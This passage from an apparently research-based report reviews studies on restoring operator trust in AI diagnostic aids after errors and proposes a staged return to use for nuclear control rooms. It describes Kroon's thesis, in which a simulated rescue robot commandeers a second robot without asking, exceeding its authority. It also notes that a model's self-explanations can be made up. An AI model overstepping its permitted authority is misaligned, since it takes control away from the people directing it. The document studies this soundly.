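An operator who noticed the aid's errors but missed most of its successes may trust it more once she sees its full record. But seeing a record can also make people less willing to use an algorithm, as Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found in the experiments in *Algorithm Aversion*. Some participants avoided the algorithm even though they recognised that it did better on average, so an operator might believe the record and still work by hand.

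Those participants learned from the record that the algorithm made mistakes. The operator in the valve case already knows that, and a record would mostly show her the AI's successes. Martell, Baweja and Dreslin (2025) studied a situation more like hers in *Mitigative Strategies for Recovering from Large Language Model Trust Violations*. In work for Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, they showed 68 people a language model's answers to 20 trivia questions, with an error on the third. After each answer, participants rated its reliability and their trust in the model.

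Trust dropped immediately after the error, then recovered quickly at first and more slowly later. It recovered far more slowly than the ratings of the answers, so participants could see that the answers were good again while still distrusting the model.

Each participant also received either confidence scores, an explanation of what the system could do, or a chance to give feedback and exercise some control. Trust recovered in the same way with all three. Since everyone received one of them, the experiment can't show whether all three worked or none did. Martell and colleagues warn that early errors may damage trust permanently, but one session of 20 questions is too short to show that.

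A record is more likely to pass the repair test if it shows where the aid is weak. An aid with an overall accuracy of 90% could have got 69 of 70 pump diagnoses right but only 21 of 30 valve diagnoses. The record should also separate diagnoses made before the repair from those made after it.

### Explaining the cause of an error

An explanation could help the operator confine her doubts to the outputs that the fault affected. Mary Dzindolet's group tested explanations in three experiments, published in 2003 as *The role of trust in automation reliance*. Students again looked for camouflaged soldiers with an automated detector, which they trusted at first. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable detectors unless the researchers explained why the detector might err. The explanation made students trust and rely on the detector more, even when that trust was unwarranted.

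The explanation therefore reduced disuse but risked over-reliance. People who know why an aid might err have a reason to excuse its errors, but they may still not know which answers to doubt.

It also matters whether the explanation mentions a fix. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) gives sample messages for a robot that has delivered something to the wrong room. In a short one, the robot says it mixed up the room numbers. In a longer one, it says there was a smudge on its camera and a member of staff has cleaned the lens. Only the longer message gives people a reason to expect the next delivery to go better.

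The choice of whom to blame had a small effect in an experiment on AI doctors. Chen, Luo and Yin (2025), in *Are you willing to forgive generative AI doctors?*, asked 512 people on a Chinese survey platform to imagine an AI doctor giving them advice about fish oil supplements that contradicted what they already knew. Average trust, on a seven-point scale, fell from 5.35 to 3.19, then rose to 3.88 after the AI doctor tried to repair it, a recovery of about a third of the loss. Every participant saw some attempt at repair, so the study doesn't show how much trust would have returned without one.

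Chen and colleagues varied three features of the recovery message:

| Feature | Trust afterwards | Trust afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Who took the blame | The system, for retrieving inaccurate information: 3.99 | The user, for giving too little information: 3.77 |
| Kind of support | Sympathy: 3.98 | Detailed advice: 3.77 |
| Appearance | Human-like doctor: 4.03 | Ordinary chat window: 3.72 |

Each feature explained less than 2% of the variation in trust. Blame mattered mainly in the ordinary chat window, where trust averaged 3.96 when the system took the blame and 3.49 when the user was blamed. With the human-like doctor, the two averages were almost equal. A control-room aid is probably more like the chat window, so blaming the operator's question for a wrong diagnosis seems a bad idea, especially if it is untrue.

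### Confidence figures and stated limits

A confidence figure comes with the output, before anyone knows whether the output is wrong. If the figures are accurate, an operator can accept a diagnosis marked 95% and check one marked 50%, as the repair test requires. Three-state alarms, which researchers have tried in nuclear simulators, also give operators more information than a simple alarm.

Kox, Siegling and Kerstholt (2022), in *Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams*, tested whether stating an AI's certainty affects trust among 64 civilians and 65 soldiers. Participants watched first-person videos of searches through two abandoned buildings, in which a small drone scouted each floor and gave audio advice. In one building, the advice included a certainty figure, such as 70% certainty that the floor was clear. On the second floor of each building, the drone reported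 no danger, but participants then encountered a thief or a smoking bomb. They rated their trust in the drone on a six-point scale after the first floor, right after the error and after the advice for the third floor.

Among the civilians, the certainty figure made almost no difference to trust before the error. Afterwards, trust was 0.43 points higher with the figure than without it. This smaller loss of trust is reasonable if the figures were accurate, because a drone that reports 70% certainty should be wrong three times in ten. The soldiers also trusted the drone slightly more overall when it gave a figure, but the figure did not significantly reduce their loss of trust after the error.

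The three figures in the study were 80%, 70% and 75%, too close together to help anyone decide which advice to check. Participants also saw too little of the drone to learn whether its figures were accurate. And a confidence figure can be high despite an important fault. In the valve case, the aid could have been highly confident about valve A because nothing in its data showed that somebody had swapped the labels.

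Designers can also tell people in advance where a system is weak. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 418 people in Britain who judged an AI's assessments of 15 photographs of skin lesions. Each assessment included a score for the likelihood of cancer and another for how familiar the image was to the model. Five groups got different introductions. One saw no examples, one saw examples of confident predictions, one saw examples of unconfident predictions, and one saw both. The fifth group also saw both, and learned that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the AI's answer.

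This study had participants rate their trust in each prediction and compared the ratings with the AI's actual performance. Compared with seeing no examples, only the introduction that described the AI's limits made a reliable difference to how well trust matched performance, and it did so in only three of the six trust comparisons, one for each measure of the AI's performance. On average, the introductions explained about 3% of the variation in this match, while the set of 15 cases that participants saw explained about 31%.

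Participants in the study by Ventura and colleagues did not become better calibrated as they worked through the cases, perhaps because the researchers did not tell them whether each assessment was right. Operators often do not get this feedback either, and a list of known limits cannot replace finding out later which valve had failed. The study also did not record whether people would have acted on the assessments, so it measures how well calibrated their trust was but does not show whether appropriate trust can be restored.

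### Apologies

Kox and colleagues tested an apology in the same drone experiment. After the error, half of the participants heard that a camera fault had caused the wrong advice and that the drone was sorry for putting them in danger. The others heard nothing. The table gives average trust for everyone in each sample, whether or not they heard the apology.

| Participants | Before the error | After the error | After the repair stage |
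|---|---|---|---|
| Civilians | 4.45 | 2.73 | 3.29 |
| Soldiers | 4.19 | 2.71 | 3.43 |

Civilians who heard the apology regained 0.80 points of trust, compared with 0.34 for those who did not. Some trust returned without an apology, as it did in the driving simulator, and the apology added about half a point. The message both expressed regret and gave a cause for the error, so the experiment cannot show which part helped.

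The apology had no significant effect on the soldiers. Some told the researchers that admitting a mistake is normal in the military, but saying sorry is not. Control-room staff may have similar habits, in which case "the diagnosis was wrong" could work better than saying sorry. But with 65 soldiers, the study could have missed a modest effect, and the soldiers and civilians differed in sex and age as well as profession.

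An apology may also repair trust less well after a mistake in giving information than after a mistake in physical help. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), which studied robots in construction-style tasks, found that apologies repaired trust better after a failed delivery than after a failed information task. This is mildly discouraging for control rooms, where a diagnostic aid's job is to give information. The study also found that people aged 18 to 24 soon lost the trust they had regained, while those aged 25 to 30 kept it.

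After a chatbot apologises for inventing facts, people may still wait for it to perform better before they trust it again. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) compares responses to chatbot apologies after different kinds of error. When the chatbot had invented something, about 20% of responses made trust conditional on its future performance, and about 18% expressed outright or lasting distrust. After an ordinary factual error, the figures were about 12% and 9%.

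### Letting people change the output

Some people may avoid an algorithm because they cannot step in when they think it is wrong. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) tested this by asking 288 people to forecast how 20 school students had ranked in a maths test. Participants could use their own forecasts or those of a statistical model, and more accurate forecasts earned them more money. They knew the model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

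When participants could not change the model's forecasts, 32% chose the model. When they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 76% chose it, and their forecasts were more accurate as a result. The amount of control hardly mattered. In another experiment, with 816 people, 47% chose the model when they could change nothing, 68% when they could adjust its forecasts by up to 2 percentiles, and 71% when they could adjust them by up to 10.

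Another experiment came closer to testing trust repair because participants used the model before deciding whether to keep it. They made 10 forecasts, learned how well they had done and then chose a method for the next 10. Those who had been able to adjust the model's forecasts were more willing to keep using it after seeing its errors. In the long run, limited adjustment also led to more accurate forecasts than unlimited adjustment.

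These results are among the best for any repair method, because Dietvorst and colleagues measured choices and accuracy as well as opinions. But accuracy improved because the model was better than most participants, so using it more was bound to help. The results do not show that people changed the forecasts that most needed changing, and if the model had been faulty, the same willingness to use it would have done harm.

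Greater use of a model does not always improve accuracy. In an experiment reported in an earlier draft of the paper, 1,040 people ranked American states by their number of airline passengers. Letting people replace 10 of the model's 20 forecasts raised the share who chose the model from 47% to 77%, but their forecasts were no more accurate.

A diagnosis is also harder to adjust than a forecast, because it names a part, such as valve A, rather than a number that an operator could move by two percentiles. The nearest equivalent might be to let an operator exclude a sensor she distrusts and ask for a new diagnosis. That would have helped in the valve case if the operator had suspected the right sensor.

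### Adjusting messages while people work

A system could also try to detect when a person's trust is too high or too low and respond at once. Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, built a chatbot that did this and tried it with 15 people on hiring, financial and legal tasks. After each step, a program calculated:

gap = estimated human trust − estimated trustworthiness

Both estimates ran from 0 to 1. If trust was too high by more than a set threshold (0.06 to 0.08), the participant saw an on-screen message to check the output carefully. If it was too low by more than the threshold, the participant saw a message that the system generally performed well. A hidden researcher could also add instructions to the chatbot's prompt, for example to correct a flaw.

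The human side of this calculation was a model built from measurements, with a weight of about 85% on whether participants accepted or rejected an answer and 15% on their ratings. The system side was weaker and did not count how many answers were right. It started at 0.925, the language model's score on a general-knowledge benchmark, and changed when a researcher judged that something had made the system more or less trustworthy.

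Because of that starting value, the program classified all 15 participants as trusting the system too little. Their questionnaires had given initial trust values between 0.54 and 0.75. The program's standard response to that state was to reassure them, although they had not yet seen an answer from the chatbot.

The warnings had little visible effect. In 21 of the 26 steps where the program classified trust as too high and the screen showed only a warning, estimated human trust stayed the same. Correcting a flawed answer narrowed the gap between estimated trust and estimated trustworthiness in all six cases where the program classified trust as too high, but mostly because the program raised its estimate of trustworthiness after every correction. Ding and colleagues present these results as lessons for the next design and do not claim that any message changed people's trust.

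A control-room version would need independent evidence of whether each diagnosis was right, such as the maintenance team's findings. Otherwise the program could classify an operator's justified doubt as too little trust and advise her to accept a wrong diagnosis.

### Why the results conflict

Pak and Rovira have a theory that could explain some of the disagreement. They treat trust repair as persuasion, which can work by two routes. On the central route, a message contains real information about the error, and the person has the time, ability and motivation to think it through. On the peripheral route, the message appeals to emotion, or the person is too busy to examine it. They predict that repair by the central route will last, while repair by the peripheral route will fade and lose its effect with repetition.

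If they are right, the same explanation could work well at a shift handover and badly during a plant fault, when the operator has no attention to spare. The theory also predicts that repetition should strengthen a repair based on information, but *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) describes research in which repeated apologies, promises and explanations all lost their power to restore trust as errors accumulated. However, each new explanation followed another error, which gave people a good reason to stop believing the explanations.

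Researchers also mean different things by an "external" cause. In Chen and colleagues' AI-doctor study, blaming an external cause repaired trust less well than blaming the system, but *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes a robot-navigation study by Bai and Chen in which blaming external factors worked best. The external cause in the AI-doctor study was the user, and people may resent being blamed more than they mind hearing about an obstacle.

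The kind of error also affects whether trust recovers. Bai and Chen found that attributing a failure to a lack of integrity was the least effective way to restore trust. In an earlier study, Sebo and colleagues found that an apology could help when people blamed the error on a lack of competence. Operators will usually see an AI aid's wrong diagnosis as incompetence, unless they think the vendor hid a known fault.

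The experiments also differ in what they measured and in whether anybody went without the repair:

| Study | Repair | What the researchers measured | Comparison without the repair? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The role of trust in automation reliance* | Reason why the aid might err | Trust and reliance | Yes |
| Dietvorst and colleagues (2016) | Adjustable forecasts | Choice of model and accuracy | Yes |
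| Kox and colleagues | Certainty figures; apology with a cause | Trust ratings | Yes |
| Martell and colleagues | Confidence scores; explained capabilities; feedback and control | Trust and reliability ratings | No |
| Chen and colleagues | Blame, support and appearance | Trust ratings and intentions | No |
| Ventura and colleagues | Stated limits | Trust ratings, compared with the AI's performance | Yes |
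| Ding and colleagues | Warnings and prompts | Trust modelled from acceptance and ratings | No randomised comparison |

A study without a no-message group can compare messages with each other, but it cannot show how much trust would have recovered without any message. The trust ratings of civilians in Kox and colleagues' study recovered by a third of a point with no message, so a rise in ratings after a message is weak evidence that the message caused it.

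### When a message restores trust that the system has not earned

A persuasive message could make operators trust an aid that is still faulty, and the experiments support this worry. In the AI-doctor study, all participants read about the same failure and were randomly assigned a message that blamed either the system or the user. Their trust varied with the message they read. It also rose when the doctor looked human, although appearance has no bearing on the accuracy of medical advice.

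The drone's apology is an even clearer example. It mentioned a failed camera but no repair, and the drone then went on to the next floor, presumably with the same camera. Civilians who heard the apology trusted the drone's next advice more than those who heard nothing, although a careful listener might have trusted it less.

Kox and colleagues accept that raising trust is not a goal in itself and recommend trust repair for people who trust a system too little. But nobody can tell that an operator trusts an aid too little without evidence that the aid is reliable. Engineers should therefore find the cause of the error and test the correction before anyone tries to win back the operator's trust.

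The message can then give that evidence. In the valve case, the engineers could tell the operator which two labels had been swapped, when the labels were corrected, and that the aid has since diagnosed all 59 simulated faults correctly. She would know which earlier diagnoses to doubt and why the new ones deserve more trust, and a colleague could check every statement. An apology generated by the aid would add little, and a promise that the error will never happen again could reduce her trust further if the aid broke it. According to *WSM-Aware HRI*, trust falls more sharply after a broken promise than after simpler kinds of repair.

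Errors by language models are harder to explain. Engineers can identify a swapped label as the cause of an error, but they may not know why a language model gave a made-up answer, and the model's own explanation may be made up too. If they don't know the cause, they should tell operators so, even if that keeps trust low until further tests show how often the error recurs.

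## Whether practice with failures and stepwise return to use help

Practice lets an operator see for herself when the aid works and when it fails, rather than having to believe a message about it. She could practise before she starts using the aid, in training sessions where it sometimes makes mistakes (failure training). She could also practise after a real error, if the plant returned the aid to use in steps and gave it more authority only as evidence of its reliability accumulated (graduated exposure). Researchers have tested failure training several times, mainly as a way to prevent over-reliance, but there is much less evidence on graduated exposure.

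### Training with one kind of failure

Much of the evidence on failure training comes from a research group in Berlin, whose participants ran the life-support system of a simulated spacecraft. The simulation is a microworld, a simplified plant that people without an operator's licence can learn in a few hours. When something breaks, an automated aid raises an alarm, diagnoses the fault and recommends a response. Participants can check the diagnosis by clicking on tanks, flow meters and graphs, each of which shows its reading for ten seconds. They do two smaller tasks at the same time, so checking takes attention away from those.

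In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey used this simulation with 24 engineering students, one of whom they later excluded. They warned all the students that the aid could fail. In training, the aid worked perfectly for half of the students but failed to report two of the ten faults for the rest, and the experimenter made sure they found out. In the 100-minute test that followed, the aid missed the 10th and 13th faults and misdiagnosed the 14th.

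| | Trained with missed faults | Only warned |
|---|---|---|
| Readings checked per minute while the aid was silent | 19.1 | 14.4 |
| Overlooked the first fault that the aid missed | 18% | 80% |
| Overlooked the second fault that the aid missed | 18% | 22% |

Training helped students considerably with the first missed fault. On the second, students who had only been warned did almost as well as those who had been trained, presumably because they had learned the same lesson from the first. In a plant, though, the first missed fault could cause serious damage.

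The training did not make students less likely to follow the wrong diagnosis. About 74% of them followed it, in nearly equal numbers from the two groups. Those who had practised with missed faults watched the plant more closely while the aid was silent, but they did not check its diagnoses any more carefully.

In an earlier experiment by the Berlin group, Bahner and colleagues gave people wrong diagnoses in training instead of missed faults. Those people later checked diagnoses more thoroughly but did not watch the plant more closely between alarms, although the second result came from an exploratory analysis. In both experiments, doubt about one function of the aid did not spread to the other. In Muir and Moray's simulated plant, however, distrust spread between two functions of one component. The Berlin results suggest that one error may not discredit everything an aid does, but they also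 mean that training has to cover each kind of error.

In another experiment, 45 participants trained for three and a half hours on a simulated process with an automatic repair system, then took a three-hour test a week later. In training, the system was fully reliable for one group, sometimes missed faults for another and sometimes misdiagnosed them for the third. In the test, everyone encountered both kinds of failure. People who had trained with missed faults were very likely to accept a wrong diagnosis, perhaps because every diagnosis they had seen in training was correct. Training also left the groups with different levels of trust, but these differences disappeared during the test.

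Trainers should therefore include both missed faults and wrong diagnoses, and tell operators how often the real aid fails. If the aid misses two faults in ten during training but only two in a thousand in real use, an operator who takes the training rate as typical may ignore the aid when it is right. These experiments mainly counted the failures that people overlooked or followed, so they provide little evidence on whether training made people reject correct diagnoses.

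### How trust and checking change after an early error

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, studied people after the aid made a single wrong diagnosis. Their 88 engineering students first learned to find faults in the spacecraft simulation without the aid. *Misuse of automation*, an earlier account of the same experiment by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, reports that the students had to pass a test before taking part. The researchers then told them that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and that they should always check its diagnoses.

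For half of the students, the aid misdiagnosed the first fault of the session. It then gave either five or 20 correct diagnoses in a row. It gave everyone a wrong diagnosis at the end.

Trust fell sharply after the early error, despite the warning, and was still low after five correct diagnoses. It took about 20 correct diagnoses to make up for the loss, and even then trust stayed lower than among students who had seen no early error. This count fits the valve case better than minutes in a driving simulator do, because each success was a diagnosis of a separate fault. The students saw 20 diagnoses in about two hours. If the same number applied to an operator who saw one a month, she would need 20 months.

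The students' checking followed a different pattern from their trust. Throughout the session, those who had seen the early error checked more of the readings they needed to verify correct diagnoses (97.4%, compared with 92.0% among the others), without taking significantly longer. In Ebinger's driving simulator, by contrast, drivers stopped their extra monitoring while their trust was still recovering. The students had been warned to check and needed only a few clicks to do so, while the drivers had videos to watch.

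The extra checking is not a sign of disuse, since the students went on using the aid. It may also have helped them at the end, when two of the 44 who had seen an early error followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with nine of the other 44. But the benefit appears mostly in the shorter session:

| Correct diagnoses before the final wrong one | Followed it, no early error | Followed it, early error |
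|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

After 20 correct diagnoses, the groups differed by one person. The groups were too small for this to show that the protection fades, but it is a reason not to rely on a single training day for years of use.

In the experiment by Manzey and colleagues, the aid's second wrong diagnosis lowered trust less than its first. An operator who has already seen the aid fail in training might therefore lose less trust when it first fails in the plant. This is only a possibility, because the two errors also came at different points in the session and the researchers did not set out to compare them.

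Of the 11 students in their experiment who followed the final wrong diagnosis, five had opened every reading they needed to prove it wrong. When the simulation stopped and the researchers asked what the readings had shown, four of the five could not report them correctly. A log of an operator's clicks can therefore record a complete check even when the operator has not taken in the readings.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review, finds that people's bias towards an aid's advice affects experts as well as beginners and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". The Berlin results are compatible with this if "prevented" means removed completely, because experiencing failures reduced the number of people who followed wrong advice, but some still did.

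### Reducing an aid's authority after an error

After an error by an aid that carries out actions, a plant could restrict it to giving advice. This limits the damage from the next error and gives the operator more control, which might help her trust recover. *Put Words into Action* (Kroon, 2025), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, tested a version of this idea with 30 people from Kroon's social network, who were not recruited as rescue workers.

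Each participant led a simulated search-and-rescue team with two robots. One searched on its own, and the other was meant to follow the participant's orders. After about four minutes, the first robot took the second one, without asking, to help it. It then promised to do better. For half the participants, it also switched from announcing its plans to recommending them, and offered a button that would bar it from working with the other robot.

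| Average trust score | Promise only | Promise and reduced authority |
|---|---|---|
| Before the violation | 66.3 | 63.8 |
| After the violation | 60.2 | 61.7 |
| End of the mission | 58.8 | 55.1 |
| Change after the repair | −1.4 | −5.9 |

Trust did not recover in either group, and the groups did not differ significantly. A rough 95% confidence interval from the thesis's figures puts reduced authority between 13 points worse and 4 points better than the promise alone. The experiment therefore does not support reducing authority, but it could have missed a small benefit.

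Kroon suggests that the button may have kept reminding people of the violation. It also gave them another thing to manage in a task that some already found confusing. The simulation slowed down badly as it ran, which could have lowered trust in both groups.

Nine of the 15 participants who had the button used it to forbid the robots from working together. Eight of those nine later lifted the ban at least once, giving authority back in steps they chose themselves. The thesis does not report whether they lifted it because the robot had behaved well or because they needed the help.

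The robot had exceeded its authority, so reducing that authority at least addressed the right problem. If an aid misdiagnoses a valve, taking away its power to act does not make its diagnoses any better.

Limiting how much an aid does by itself does not necessarily make people better at catching its wrong diagnoses. In an experiment with 56 students, Manzey and colleagues compared an aid that only diagnosed faults with one that also recommended actions and one that carried them out once the student agreed. Up to half of the students followed the first wrong diagnosis, whichever aid they had. However, Manzey and colleagues also describe Sarter and Schroeder's earlier study of pilots in icing conditions, in which wrong information did more harm when the system also recommended what to do. Limiting what an aid does may therefore help in some tasks, but operators still need to check the diagnosis.

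### How researchers could test a staged return

None of these experiments, in a control room or elsewhere, returned a failed aid to use in steps based on its performance. Kroon's robot lost one level of authority and, however well it performed afterwards, could regain it only if a participant chose to press a button.

A trial design from medicine could be adapted to fill this gap. In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) address the problem that people change how they use an algorithm as they get used to it. They reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithms that assist people and found that only 51 dealt with this. In their design, some people always have the algorithm, some never do, and others start or stop using it at staggered times, so researchers can compare people at the same moment who have had different amounts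 of experience with it.

They define four effects. Here is an invented example for operators diagnosing faults in a simulator:

| Operators | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|
| Never had the aid | 80% |
| Using the aid for the first time | 86% |
| Have used the aid throughout | 83% |
| Used the aid until now, then lost it | 76% |

The immediate effect of the aid is a gain of 6 percentage points (86 − 80). The habituation effect, the change as operators get used to the aid, is a loss of 3 points (83 − 86). Together they make up the global effect, a gain of 3 points (83 − 80). The skilling effect is a loss of 4 points (76 − 80), because these operators now do worse without the aid than people who never had it. If real operators behaved like this, suspending an aid after an error would leave them performing worse than if they had never had it, and they would need practice at working by hand.

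To study recovery, researchers could show every crew the same error and then return the repaired aid on different dates, or in steps to some crews and all at once to others. One plant has too few crews for a precise answer, so the study would probably need simulators at several sites. Wang and Baiocchi assume that the algorithm stays the same throughout the trial, and note that many language models fall outside the setting they analyse.

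### A proposed sequence

The sequence below is a proposal that draws on the experiments above. Nobody has shown that it restores appropriate trust, and the numbers are starting points for discussion. Engineers would first look for the cause of the error and correct it.

| Step | How the plant uses the aid | Move up when | Move back when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Engineers run it on recordings of past events and on simulated faults, including the event it got wrong | It makes no errors in 299 varied cases | (Lowest step) |
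| Silent running | It receives live data beside the crew, but its diagnoses go to a log that the crew cannot see | Three months have passed and engineers have compared every logged diagnosis with the confirmed cause, without finding an error | It makes any error: return to replay |
| Advice with mandatory checking | The operator records her own diagnosis, then sees the aid's and checks it | It makes no errors in 59 new cases, most of them in the simulator, and crews catch the wrong diagnoses that trainers add | It makes an error: return to silent running |
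| Normal use | The diagnosis appears at once, and the plant's usual checks still apply | (Highest step) | It makes an error: return to mandatory checking for the equipment affected, or for everything if the cause is unknown |

In the valve case, replay should use the copy of the aid installed at the plant, with its actual settings. A clean copy tested in the laboratory would have passed, because nobody had swapped the labels there.

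With silent running, the aid's record can grow even if no operator is willing to use it. The crew still has to see the results, for example at a monthly review, or only the engineers' trust will change. The causes also need independent confirmation, because if the engineers take the crew's diagnosis as the right answer, they will count the aid as wrong whenever it was right and the crew was not.

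At the checking step, the operator should write down her diagnosis before she sees the aid's, and then note a reading that would prove the aid wrong. This guards against the problem in the Berlin experiments, where people opened the right displays without absorbing the information on them. Writing these down takes time, so a plant may need to limit the practice to the simulator and to faults that develop slowly.

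At this step, trainers would also plant wrong diagnoses and missed faults in simulator sessions and count how many correct and wrong diagnoses each crew accepts. This matters because an aid could pass every test while operators still ignored it or accepted all its diagnoses. The planted errors would not count against the aid.

A staged return leaves the crew without a good aid for as long as it lasts. A cautious plant could keep an aid on silent running for years, much as staff at Guam left the altitude warning restricted. Each step should therefore have a date by which somebody must decide whether to go to the next step, go back a step or withdraw the aid.

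### How many correct diagnoses are enough

The numbers 59 and 299 come from a short calculation. If an aid gets a fraction p of its diagnoses wrong and its errors are independent, the chance that it gets n diagnoses in a row right is (1 − p)ⁿ. To have 95% confidence that the error rate is below p, engineers need a run so long that an aid with an error rate of p would manage it no more than 5% of the time:

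(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

An AI with a 5% error rate has a 5.1% chance of getting 58 diagnoses right in a row (0.95⁵⁸) and a 4.8% chance of getting 59 right (0.95⁵⁹), so 59 correct diagnoses are just enough to bring the chance below 5%. For small error rates, the number needed is roughly 3 divided by the error rate.

| Error rate to rule out | Correct diagnoses needed in a row | Time needed at one a month |
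|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 5 years |
| 1% | 299 | 25 years |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 250 years |
| One in a million | About 3 million | 250,000 years |

The last row is the failure rate that Bye gives for nuclear process control. No plant could show that a diagnostic aid meets this rate by counting its correct answers, which is one reason to keep a person or an independent system checking the aid.

Requiring a perfect run also fails many good aids. An aid that is wrong 1% of the time is well within a 5% limit, but it has a 45% chance of making at least one error in 59 cases. Engineers can reduce this risk with a longer test that allows one or two errors. At most one error in 93 cases, or two in 124, supports the same conclusion as none in 59, and the good aid's chance of failing drops to 24% or 13%. Engineers have to choose the test beforehand, because extending it after each error gives a bad aid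 extra chances to pass.

### Why the real evidence is weaker than the count

Real faults are rare, so most of the cases will come from simulators and old recordings, which may be easier than the next real fault or different from it. The mix of cases also matters. Suppose an aid gets 59 cases right, of which 54 concern pumps and five concern valves. All 59 together rule out an overall error rate of 5% for that mix, but the five valve cases are compatible with an error rate of up to 45% on valves. To rule out 5% separately for each of five types of equipment, engineers would need 59 cases of each, or 295 in total.

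Cases can also be too similar to count as separate evidence. Engineers might build 60 cases from 12 simulated faults by running each fault at five power levels. If the aid always gets all five versions of a fault right or all five wrong, they have only 12 independent cases. A perfect score then rules out error rates above 22%, whereas with 60 independent cases it would rule out rates above 5%. The effective number of independent cases will usually be between 12 and 60, and engineers can increase it by adding new faults instead of new versions of old ones.

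Updates are a bigger problem for AI aids than for older automation. A reliability record applies only to the version that produced it, because a new language model, a changed prompt or an edited sensor list may introduce errors that the old version did not make. Repairing an aid after an error also changes it, so its earlier successes are weak evidence about the repaired version. If a vendor updates an aid every three months and the plant has one real fault a month, each version will diagnose about three real faults before the next update. Even if all three diagnoses are correct, they rule out only error rates above 63%.

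After an update, the aid should therefore go back to replay, though the later steps can be shorter if the change was small and the results are good. Retesting takes much less work if plants keep the full sensor data from every real event, because engineers can then run each new version on all of the events in a day. The developers must not have used the same recordings to build or adjust the update, because an aid can do well on cases it was tuned to and still fail on the next one. The plant therefore has to keep some recordings that the vendor cannot see.

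## What nuclear studies and regulators' guidance show

Much of the evidence on how people react to a machine's errors comes from studies of drivers, students judging photographs and people imagining a flight. Nuclear researchers have run experiments with emergency procedures, alarms and control-room displays, some with licensed operators. These experiments are closer to the work in the valve case, but most were designed to study how automation affects performance and workload, with trust as a secondary question.

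### Two experiments with a simulated loss of power

The most detailed nuclear data on trust in faulty automation come from students. In *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6*, Watkins, Grasso and colleagues report two experiments that the NRC ran with the University of Central Florida. Experiment 6 had 45 participants with an average age of 21, and Experiment 7 had 31 with an average age of 22. None had operated a nuclear plant's controls. After some training, they worked through a modified emergency procedure for a plant that had lost all alternating-current power.

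Each student played one of two reactor operators, while researchers played the other operator and the supervisor from a script. The controls appeared on touchscreens. The team had removed the physics from the simulator to give every student the same experience, so a wrong answer presumably did not make the emergency worse.

A separate screen showed the procedure and the automation's result for each step. In a checking step, the automation reported whether something was in the right state, such as a valve being open. In a detection step, it monitored a gauge for a change, and in a response step, it could operate a control. Students also had to monitor 12 other gauges without the automation's help.

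Experiment 6 compared two levels of automation. Under management by consent, students had to approve or overrule each result. Under management by exception, the automation went ahead unless they overruled it within a set time. Every student was due to complete one scenario at each level. In both scenarios, the automation gave wrong results in two of the 25 steps.

Students responded faster under management by exception (7.3 seconds, compared with 8.8 in the other scenario) but felt more time pressure. Their trust did not differ significantly between the two scenarios. Average scores on the Jian checklist, which ranges from 12 to 84, were in the mid-50s in both.

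This does not support the idea that people lose trust more easily in automation that can act by itself. But it is a weak test, because both errors came in checking steps. The automation misreported the state of the plant but never operated the wrong control.

Watkins and colleagues conclude that students trusted the automation too little, given that it was right about 90% of the time. The checklist scores can't establish this, because no score corresponds to 90% reliability. Two wrong results in 25 steps is also a poor record for an emergency procedure, so a student who checked everything behaved sensibly.

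### Why similar trust scores do not show that errors were harmless

Experiment 7 used management by consent throughout and varied the workload instead. A blue box on the screen marked the exact control the student needed in the easier scenario and a group of controls in the harder one. The researchers also added 20 power-change steps, in which students approved the automation's suggested rate if it was below 50 megawatts per minute and rejected it if it was higher. The automation was wrong in six of the 45 steps in each scenario.

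The researchers expected these failures to lower trust, especially when workload was high. But trust did not differ significantly between the two scenarios, and the researchers inferred that occasional failures had little effect on trust in the short term.

The experiment cannot support that inference. Each scenario contained six failures, so there was no failure-free comparison, and students filled in the checklist only after each scenario, so they never rated this automation before its first error. If trust had fallen from 65 to 55 in both scenarios, the comparison would still have shown no difference. Experiment 6 has the same problem, since each of its scenarios contained two failures.

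Students answered questions about automation in general before using the simulator. Those who said they were more willing to rely on automation also trusted the simulator's automation more afterwards. In Experiment 6, this general attitude accounted for 14% to 18% of the variation in trust. Some of the differences between students after the errors therefore probably existed before the simulation.

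The failures might have had little effect on these students for two other reasons, even if similar failures would trouble an operator. The researchers had told the students that the automation would sometimes be wrong, and a student who approved a wrong result without noticing the error had no reason to trust the automation less.

A better test would give some students a failure-free scenario and ask everyone about their trust before the first error, just after it and after a run of correct results. Comparing the first scenario with the second would also help a little, because students had encountered six failures by the end of the first and 12 by the end of the second.

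### What the acceptance rates count

Watkins and colleagues also measured "automation dependence", which they define as the share of steps in which a student followed the automation's recommendation. It was 47% for detection and 94% for checking. Students seem to have accepted the automation's help with checking and refused it with detection, but the formulas for the two figures count different things.

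| Type of step in Experiment 7 | Steps per scenario | Wrong results from the automation | Students' accuracy | "Automation dependence" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking | 17 | 2 | 94% | 94% |
| Detection | 4 | 1 | 83% | 47% |
| Response | 4 | 1 | 92% | 74% |
| Power change | 20 | 2 | 97% | 97% |

For checking and power changes, the formula adds correct acceptances to correct rejections, which gives accuracy, so the last two columns match. A student who accepted all 15 correct checking results and rejected both wrong ones would score 100% for dependence, although she had followed the automation in only 88% of the steps.

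The accuracy figures show that students caught many of the errors. On average, they made just under one mistake in 17 checking steps. Even if every mistake was a failure to reject a wrong result, they caught at least 52% of the wrong results. By the same reasoning, they caught at least 73% of the unsafe power rates, which they could recognise by comparing one number with 50.

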